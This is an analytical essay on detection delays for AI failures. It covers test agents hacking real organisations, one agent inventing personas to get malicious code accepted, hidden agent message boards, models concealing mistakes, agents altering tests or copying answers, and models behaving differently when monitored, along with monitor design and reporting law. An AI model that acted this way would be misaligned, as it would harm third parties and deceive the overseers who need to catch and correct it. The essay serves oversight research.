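The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed an incident within three days. Its *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, all between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

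On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from one of its test systems. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Finding all 19 actions then took hours and days of automated scanning and expert reading.

AISI was somewhat lucky that general security monitoring raised an alert, because it had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation. AISI says such a monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. An agent that set off no security alert might have gone unnoticed until somebody read the transcripts. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and may find cases that went undetected for much longer.

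This incident was also an undisclosed substitution, since one agent invented several people to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public was suspicious too, and opened the code only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI doesn't say when the two became suspicious or whether they realised they were dealing with an AI. Like Cursor's customers, they had a practical reason to check what they received and could judge it without knowing who had produced it.

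Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Axios gives no dates for the hacks or their discovery, so the detection delay cannot be calculated.

Lemieux and Abouzeid describe two less serious cases inside laboratories. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, and a monitor that covered 20% of samples caught this six weeks later. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent declined part of its research task, and later agents that read its notes declined too. The usual metrics looked normal, and people noticed the refusals after three days.

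### Agents that outsiders found in public records

Outsiders cannot search a developer's logs, but agents that reach the internet sometimes leave public traces. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small German wiki for programmers. Its authors found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Reuters. Most of the activity they describe took place between late May and late June, so about three months passed before anyone outside OpenAI is known to have identified it.

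Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators had begun deleting the agents' pages much earlier, in June. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, so every visitor could see a strong clue to where the pages came from. But moderators have little reason to find out who wrote unwanted pages once deleting them has solved the problem.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which led the researchers to believe that the company had discovered the posts and kept quiet. If so, OpenAI knew by late June, more than ten weeks before the public did. According to a Reuters report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which suggests a later date. Both accounts could be right if the first employees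 to see the wiki didn't tell anyone senior. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, so it wouldn't have belonged in that incident report, and that OpenAI had acted in good faith.

Once volunteers knew what to look for, they kept finding other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The research laboratory Transluce searched the public records of urlquery.net, a web security service, and found about 30,000 scans that agents might have requested, according to Cable, Chiu and colleagues' *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026). The agents had also tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government site. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that none of the attempts succeeded.

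Cable and colleagues trace the activity back to at least 6 March 2026, and perhaps to November 2025. They published on 23 September, so the March activity went publicly unnoticed for up to 201 days. By their dating, the activity began at least two months before the known incidents at Hugging Face, the German wiki and RubyGems, a software registry. Anthropic's fourth incident, in January, came before the March activity but after the uncertain traces from November. Cable and colleagues link only some of the activity to the agents previously attributed to OpenAI.

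A week later the team published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), which added evidence from a Portuguese web archive. The researchers found two more failed hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education site and one against Library and Archives Canada. They have found no case in these records of agents obtaining non-public information. This may help explain why the site owners apparently raised no public alarm, since failed requests are routine for a large website.

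### Alarms and searches

The table compares the cases whose dates are known at least roughly. An asterisk marks a publication date used as the discovery date, so the true delay could be shorter.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Delay | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 6–8 months | Preparing logs for an outside reviewer |
| Agents on urlquery.net | From 6 March | 23 September* | Up to 201 days | Outsiders searching public records |
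| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 85–114 days | Scan of stored logs |
| Agents on the German wiki | From late May | Late August | About three months | Outsiders searching the internet |
| Hugging Face attack, found by OpenAI | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Alert, then contact with the victim |
| Hugging Face attack, found by the victim | From 11 July | By 16 July* | At most 5 days | Security monitoring |
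| AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | At most 3 days | Security monitoring |

Failures discovered through an alarm had gone unnoticed for days, while those discovered by searching old records had gone unnoticed for months. This difference may overstate how much alarms shorten delays, because a search of old records can find only what every alarm has missed. Alarms may also go off mainly for acts that are easy to notice, such as an attack on a large company's servers or an unusual stream of data.

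The dates show how much one disclosure can speed up the next discovery. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July helped OpenAI identify its own part on 20 July. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic found the January case while preparing for an outside review. The chance of discovery seems to have risen sharply once people knew such failures happened, as it did for companies that Arthur Andersen had audited. All the failures in the table were known by the end of September, and they came from a few organisations that chose to publish or left public traces. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that a record selected in this way cannot show how common the failures are.

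### Failures in released products

Test runs have no customers, so if nobody is assigned to read their output, there may be no one to complain. This probably helps explain Anthropic's long delays. Two well-known failures in released products in 2025 came to light largely through users.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing poor ideas. Users complained publicly within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after the release. The following week, the company said that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, much as other editors had doubted Blanchard before Wired published her. But OpenAI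 had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the favourable results.

Anthropic took longer to recognise a subtler problem that summer. Three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. According to the company's postmortem, the first began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, after complaints became more frequent and persistent. A change on 29 August made that fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The company deployed the first fix on 4 September, 30 days after the first fault began.

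Anthropic's routine tests had missed the decline that users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the logged conversations in which the problem had appeared. The difference between three days for the GPT-4o update and three weeks for the first Claude fault fits the theory of change detection, which predicts that larger changes are found sooner. The GPT-4o update changed the tone of a great many answers, whereas the first Claude fault left more than 99% of requests unaffected.

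Two cases are too few to give a typical delay for products, and both companies have millions of users who compare experiences online. A small firm whose model drafts replies to a few dozen customers a week could have the same 0.8% fault for a year without receiving enough complaints to recognise a pattern.

### The *Evaluation Blindness* dataset

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) presents a larger collection of 36 documented AI system failures, drawn from court papers, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and news reports. Bajaj, an independent researcher, calls a failure "evaluation-blind" when every measurement in use has the same distribution as in normal operation, to within some tolerance, and no other signal differs. The operator cannot detect such a failure through its existing measurements, so it goes unnoticed until someone adds a new one, a person reviews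 the outputs, or the harm shows up elsewhere.

In one study that Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive checks while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would have missed this change.

Bajaj distinguishes two kinds of blindness. Blindness is incidental if the available signals could have revealed the failure but nobody had set up the right check, and structural if no check on those signals could have revealed it. By this definition, Anthropic's 2026 incidents were incidental, because the transcripts contained the evidence. OpenAI's alarms worked but staff underestimated them, so its failure to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face was not blindness of either kind.

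Bajaj classifies 19 of the 36 failures (53%) as silent, meaning no alert went off. The table gives the figures for the five classes with real incidents.

| Failure class | Real incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as outdated documents supplied to the model | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
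| Model drift, a change in the model's behaviour that its operator did not make | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation, a fault in the tests or monitoring | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |

Some infrastructure failures are detected within about six minutes, while Bajaj describes evaluation failures as lasting for months. This difference makes sense because an overloaded server produces an error message, whereas a model that invents a court case produces an ordinary-looking paragraph and a faulty test produces a reassuring score. In one drift case from March 2023, developers noticed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and their forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began.

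The exact times are much less reliable than their order. Bajaj defines silent failures as ones discovered weeks to months later, and labels 19 of the 36 failures silent. If those 19 had all taken that long, the median for all 36 would also be weeks, but Bajaj gives it as 72 hours. The label seems to reflect how people discovered a failure more than how long they took.

The dataset also includes 14 synthetic cases, which Bajaj composed from anonymised patterns at companies. The 53% figure rightly excludes them, but other columns may include them by mistake. Bajaj reports that 71% of the real infrastructure incidents were of critical or high severity, which is impossible with only four incidents. The percentage matches five out of seven, and adding the three synthetic infrastructure incidents brings the total to seven. The median times for infrastructure, integration and drift could contain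 the same mistake.

The 53% includes five evaluation failures that count as silent by definition, because the broken part is the one that should have raised the alarm. Without them, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj alone labelled the full set of incidents. A second engineer, whose own paper Bajaj cites, labelled 20 of them and agreed on every failure class, but didn't check the detection times or which failures were silent. The material also includes some systems that aren't AI in the usual sense, such as Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 British sub-postmasters.

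The incidents also did enough harm to reach a court, a regulator or a newspaper, so minor failures are largely missing. Bajaj suspects evaluation failures are the most undercounted. A company whose test misses a problem has no reason to write a postmortem, and its customers can't complain about a test they don't know about.

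## What detection delay implies for monitoring and for the rules

A company that runs an AI model is much better placed to notice trouble than CADA's listeners were. But the model may react to being watched, which a synthetic radio voice can't do.

### How far the comparison holds

The company knows it is running a model, so it can start checking on the first day without waiting for anyone to get suspicious. It can record every command the model gives, have software scan the records as they arrive, and return to them months later. It also has a motive to look, because customers and regulators will blame it for what the model does. Once its staff recognise a failure in one place, they can search for it everywhere else the model has run, as Anthropic did, whereas nobody could have searched every radio station for voices like Thy's.

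However, Thy sounded the same whether or not anyone was listening closely, and a capable model may be less consistent. Models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on tests by Britain's AISI. More monitoring could then reduce the number of recorded problems without improving how models behave when no one is monitoring them.

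This makes even a lower flag count hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as another model, Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, limits what such results show.

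A model may also do something unwanted without any person seeing it. Thy's exposure began with a tip-off, and several editors had privately rejected Margaux Blanchard before anyone exposed her. But a model may work most closely with copies of itself. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the OpenAI case and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet the recorded warnings came from security tools and staff. If 700 people shared a secret, they would find it very hard to keep. Employees can still tip someone off about a company's conduct, such as managers ignoring an alert, but only if they know about it.

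The clues that worked best against impostors were documents they didn't control, such as staff records and invoices. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a network log on a machine it can't reach. The agent might write a misleading account of what it is doing, but the log will still show which servers it contacted.

Developers are monitoring their models more than they used to. In November 2026, OpenAI said it monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses involving tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December study from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

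The reasoning behind the discovery-rate model also applies to a faulty AI model, although the five months that Thy lasted does not predict how long the fault would go unnoticed. The delay depends on how much someone examines and how likely an examination is to succeed. An operator can choose the first and measure the second, which no radio audience could do.

### How many bad events pass before the first catch

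Suppose an operator reviews a share q of its records, chosen at random, and a reviewer who reads a record of a bad event recognises it with probability s. The operator then catches each bad event with probability q × s. If the events are independent, the average number of events up to and including the first catch is

1 ÷ (q × s)

With q = 1% and s = 80%, the operator catches 0.8% of bad events, so the first catch comes at the 125th event on average, after 124 have gone unnoticed. About one time in 20, the first catch takes more than 370 events.

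The formula measures delay in events, not days. If the model does something bad once a day, 125 events take about four months. At once a month, they take more than ten years, although the total harm may be no greater.

| Share reviewed (q) | Chance that a review succeeds (s) | Average events to first catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 125 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 |
| 10% | 80% | 12.5 |
| 100% | 20% | 5 |
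| 100% | 80% | 1.25 |

An operator that reads 1% of its records gains little from better reviewers. Even perfect reviewers would only reduce the average number of bad events that have occurred by the time one is caught from 125 to 100. Software that reads every record would reduce it to five, even if it recognised only one bad event in five.

Catching nothing is also more informative when every record is reviewed. Suppose review catches 80% of the bad events in the records it covers. An operator who has reviewed 1% of records and caught nothing can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that 370 bad events have occurred. If the operator had reviewed every record and caught nothing, it could rule out two or more.

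But s is an average, so it can hide a blind spot like the one that let the flawless synthetic hosts go undetected. If five kinds of bad event were equally common, a monitor that always recognised four of them and never the fifth would also score 80%, and its quick first catch would be falsely reassuring.

### Stored logs, planted cases and outside reports

An operator that keeps its logs can still find an event it missed at first. If it scans the stored logs every 90 days, and each scan has an 80% chance of catching a given event, the first scan comes 45 days after the event on average, and each scan that misses it adds another 90 days. The average number of misses is (1 − s)/s, where s is the chance of catching the event in each scan. Here that is 0.25, which gives an average delay of about 68 days. Weekly scans would reduce the delay to about five days.

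That calculation is optimistic, because the same software will mostly repeat its earlier mistakes. A second scan is most useful when it looks for something new or covers records the first one left out. Anthropic found its fourth incident in runs that its first search had overlooked. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that this September OpenAI was reviewing logs of agent activity going back to January 2026. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it could have reviewed only the most recent month.

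An operator can measure s by planting records of known bad events among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers find. If they find 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Across that range, the operator that reads 1% of its records could expect its first catch after about 112 to 149 events. ICML's organisers took a similar approach with their hidden phrases, testing how often models followed the instruction before relying on it.

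Planted cases have to resemble failures somebody has already thought of, so they measure s for known problems and reveal little about unknown ones. AISI faced a related difficulty when it estimated how much a monitor for cheating by models missed. It tested the monitor on cheating that people had identified by hand, but people may have overlooked the subtler cases too. AISI sensibly treats its counts as lower bounds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. Red-teaming should reveal more about unknown problems, because a person trying to get past a monitor has a reason to invent something its designers did not expect.

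Reports from outsiders add a chance of discovery that doesn't depend on the operator's own monitors. If a customer or victim reports 2% of events to someone who investigates, the operator with a 0.8% chance of catching each event can expect the first discovery after about 36 events on average, down from 125. Outsiders may also see harm that the log doesn't show. A record of a model's advice about a refund may look fine to a reviewer who doesn't know the refund policy, but a customer who fails to get the money back will know that something was wrong.

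Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that analyzing only the developer leaves out the registries, platforms and victims that also had a chance to stop the 2026 incidents. Many of these outsiders had no obvious way to link what they saw to a particular developer. A reporting address would have helped the German wiki's moderators only if they had known whose agents they were dealing with and someone at the company had read the messages.

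### Finding a problem that nobody has described

Most monitors look for particular kinds of misbehaviour, so someone has to describe the misbehaviour first. In an example from *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), an AI agent working on a programming test ran git log, which displays a project's history, and found the correct answer there. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, rated this as "a routine investigation step". It flagged the problem only after the researchers gave it a report explaining the exploit.

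Their tool, Hodoscope, directs a human reviewer to behaviour that is unusual for one group of runs compared with others:

1. It splits each run into separate actions, and a language model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out details of the particular project.
2. It places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
3. It compares groups, such as different models on the same test, and highlights areas of the map where one group is unusually common.
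4. It suggests an order for reading the actions, favouring the highlighted areas but moving around the map to avoid near-duplicates.

The reviewer decides whether the unusual behaviour is bad. Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three collections totalling more than 63,000 actions, and measured how many actions someone would have to read before finding the first confirmed problem.

| Collection | Confirmed problem | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
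|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Copying answers from the project's history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | Altering the tests in order to pass them | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, iQuest model | Looking up the fix in the project's history | 3 | 29 |

The reviewer thus had to read between 0.01% and 0.11% of the actions in the suspect group. Random reading would have required six to 23 times as many. The random result for ImpossibleBench closely matches the sampling formula. Bad actions made up 1.1% of that group, so a reader who recognises them all should need to read about 91 actions to find the first.

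The Commit0 problem was new to everyone. After the test's maintainers removed the old history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50% to 18.8%, so most of its apparent success had come from copying. Zhong and colleagues already knew about the other two kinds of cheating. Although they describe the tests as blind, those results are weaker evidence that the tool can find unknown problems.

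Hodoscope would probably not have found Anthropic's break-ins, because behaviour confined to a few runs may not form a visible cluster, as the researchers acknowledge. The tool also needs a suitable comparison group, and it loses much of its advantage if every group misbehaves equally. It measures reading effort rather than time, so the delay will be short only if someone runs it soon after the events.

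Describing a newly found kind of misbehaviour to an automated monitor can improve or worsen its detection. Zhong and colleagues gave several AI judges six examples of cheating and measured their sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 5%. GPT-4.1's sensitivity rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it focused on the examples and missed kinds of cheating it had detected without them. An operator should therefore measure s again after every change to a monitor, even one that seems certain to help.

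### The case against watching everything

Full monitoring coverage is expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts OpenAI's new monitoring at "about 20% of compute overhead", which probably means about a fifth more computing than running the models alone. For a company that spends billions on computing, that is a lot of money, and most of the time the monitoring will find nothing. Cheaper monitors may be good enough for some of it. When Zhong and colleagues replaced Hodoscope's main components with models from 2024, reviewers still reached the first problem within about four actions.

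False alarms are a bigger problem when bad events are rare. If a service produces a million records a day and ten contain a bad event, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of only 0.1% will flag eight of those ten and about 1,000 others, so roughly one flag in 126 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take 168 hours of work every day. Staff with that workload will start to dismiss alarms quickly and will eventually dismiss a real one. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert that turned out to matter.

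A second check can remove most of the false alarms before a person sees them. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and rejects 99% of the wrong ones, staff receive about seven correct flags and ten wrong ones a day, a much more reasonable workload. However, overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. OpenAI uses a similar sequence, in which probes check the model's internal activity, a model reviews the results and an agent investigates further before people respond.

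The privacy objection is also serious. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and many would not want a stranger to read those conversations. Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations while they investigated the faults in Claude in 2025, so respecting privacy can lengthen a delay. An absolute rule against access would make some failures nearly impossible to diagnose.

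Automated monitoring might still expose fewer conversations to other people than random sampling. In the example above, human reviewers would see 10,000 conversations a day from a 1% sample, but only about 1,000 from a monitor that checks every conversation, or fewer than 20 after the second check. This only partly answers the objection, because the company still has to process every conversation, and if it stores them all, the archive could leak or the company could later use it for something else. Deleting old logs protects users but removes the evidence a later scan would need. A reasonable compromise is to keep full logs where a model can run commands or reach other computers, and to keep much less from ordinary conversations. The worst of the 2026 incidents involved models that could act on other computers, and those runs were company tests that contained no customers' secrets.

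Developers can also make monitoring less reliable by using its results carelessly. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model for its visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. If a developer trains a model until the alarms stop, the model may have learned either to behave better or to avoid the alarms. Keeping some monitors out of training would make it easier to tell which has happened.

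### What a waiting period would reveal

If problems take months to emerge, one response is to wait before relying on a new model for anything important. How much a wait reveals depends on the detection latency. If the chance of discovery is constant, the share of problems discovered within t days is

1 − e^(−t ÷ mean latency)

The table applies this to four waiting periods. It uses a mean of 180 days as an illustration because some of the recorded delays were about that long. This mean is not an estimate for AI models in general.

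| Mean latency | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 15% | 28% | 39% |
| 30 days | 37% | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 days | 86% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With a mean latency of 180 days, most problems would still be undiscovered after 90 days, and discovering nine in ten would take more than a year. Reducing the mean latency to 30 days would help far more than waiting a little longer, because it would raise the share discovered within 60 days from 28% to 86%. Without that reduction, reaching 86% would take about 360 days.

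Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a wait of this length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines principles for American legislation on advanced AI. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants to limit how quickly models can help build their successors. A company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a much more capable model to improve future models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A government agency could make the period much longer.

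Amodei presents the wait as a way to limit the speed of self-improvement, not as time for finding faults, so the proposal shouldn't be judged only by the percentages above. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, judges it as a way of slowing self-improvement and finds it helpful but too short. His group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. All these forecasts are very uncertain, as Lifland acknowledges.

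The wait would still give people time to discover problems, provided that they used the model for other work in the meantime. The calculation assumes that they use it as heavily as they will later, that every problem is present from the first day, and that someone is looking throughout. People will learn almost nothing about a model that sits idle for 90 days. A waiting period of any length would also miss problems that appear only when a model does AI research, because it forbids that use. For example, it would not catch a model that behaves well until it is allowed to work on its successor.

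The assumption of a constant discovery rate also matters. Suppose half of all problems have a mean latency of seven days and half have one of 353 days, which keeps the overall mean at 180 days. A 60-day wait would then reveal 58% of problems instead of 28%, but extending it to 90 days would add only about three percentage points. The delays in the 2026 incidents were similarly split between days and months. If that pattern is typical, the first few weeks of a wait are the most valuable, and an operator should use the rest to try new kinds of search instead of leaving the same monitors running.

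### Rules that make detection unnecessary

Requiring organisations to disclose AI substitutions is a simpler remedy than improving detection. Listeners who are told at the start of a show that the presenter is synthetic don't have to work it out themselves. Australian commercial radio has had such a rule since 1 July 2026. According to ACMA, the broadcasting regulator, stations must tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regularly scheduled programme or a news broadcast.

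The rule would clearly have applied to Thy, but many listeners might still not have learned that she was AI. Cridland, in *New Australian broadcast rules*, points out that a station could apparently comply by mentioning the AI on a web page that nobody visits. Apple's podcast service requires disclosure in both the audio and the episode notes. CNET's note behind a byline shows how little a hidden disclosure may achieve. A rule that also specified where the disclosure must appear would prevent most such hidden disclosures.

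Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has a wider scope. It requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. Under it, the furniture shop's customers should learn about Dana's replacement from the first machine-written reply rather than from a letter months later.

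Readers get weaker protection than customers do. Article 50 requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. CNET said its editors had worked on every explainer, so it might have qualified for that exemption if the rule had covered it. Whether Ventures Media in Belgium would qualify depends on which of its two statements about editorial review was true. An outsider can't easily tell from a finished article whether anyone reviewed it.

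A disclosure duty also has no effect on people who ignore it until someone catches them. More than 500 ICML reviewers used a model after agreeing not to, and a freelancer who invents an entire career is unlikely to disclose AI use honestly. Enforcement therefore still depends on detection, though the problem is smaller with a company that has a licence and a reputation, because it has more to lose than an invented freelancer. Enforcement also needs usable penalties. Cridland describes ACMA as "surprisingly toothless", with one severe sanction that it uses only as a last resort. The code seems to require stations to put a complaint form online, but Cridland reads it as letting them ignore mere feedback, so listeners who suspect a synthetic host would do better to call their message a complaint.

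### Reporting deadlines start at discovery

Disclosure duties don't help with a model's unwanted behaviour, because a company can't announce in advance a failure it doesn't expect. Lawmakers have turned to incident reporting instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

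Both reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, not on when the incident happened. Under SB 53, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and neither law limits how long discovery can take. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents, so a critic can ask whether a company is following its own plan. Both laws cover only serious incidents, so a fault like the one that made some of Claude's answers worse in August 2025 would almost certainly not trigger either deadline.

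A company can therefore meet its deadline long after the harm began. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July 2026, six days after identifying three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. If the law had classed that earliest incident as critical, a report to the state on 30 July would have been well within the deadline, even though at least 91 days had passed since the break-in. According to *Media Monitor*, the Australian government has complained that OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system. That figure doesn't separate the time OpenAI took to discover the breach from the time it took to report it, and only the reporting time counts toward a deadline that starts at discovery.

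Shorter reporting deadlines therefore help little when discovery is slow. With a mean latency of 180 days, a company that takes the full 15 days to report will do so 195 days after the incident on average. A 72-hour deadline would reduce this by 6%, to 183 days. Halving the latency and keeping the 15-day deadline would reduce it to 105 days. A short deadline is still worth having when harm is continuing and victims can protect themselves, for instance by replacing stolen passwords, because each day of delay after discovery can then add to the harm.

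A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't encourage a company to look for incidents. If it never searches its logs, it may never have anything to report, while a competitor that searches thoroughly will have to report embarrassing incidents. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring developers to scan the logs of their most capable models within a fixed number of days, or to publish the share of planted cases that their monitors catch. Amodei's outline contains neither requirement, but it calls for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee, and verify that safety practices work as described. These evaluators could ask when anyone last searched the logs, and could search them without waiting for someone to discover an incident.
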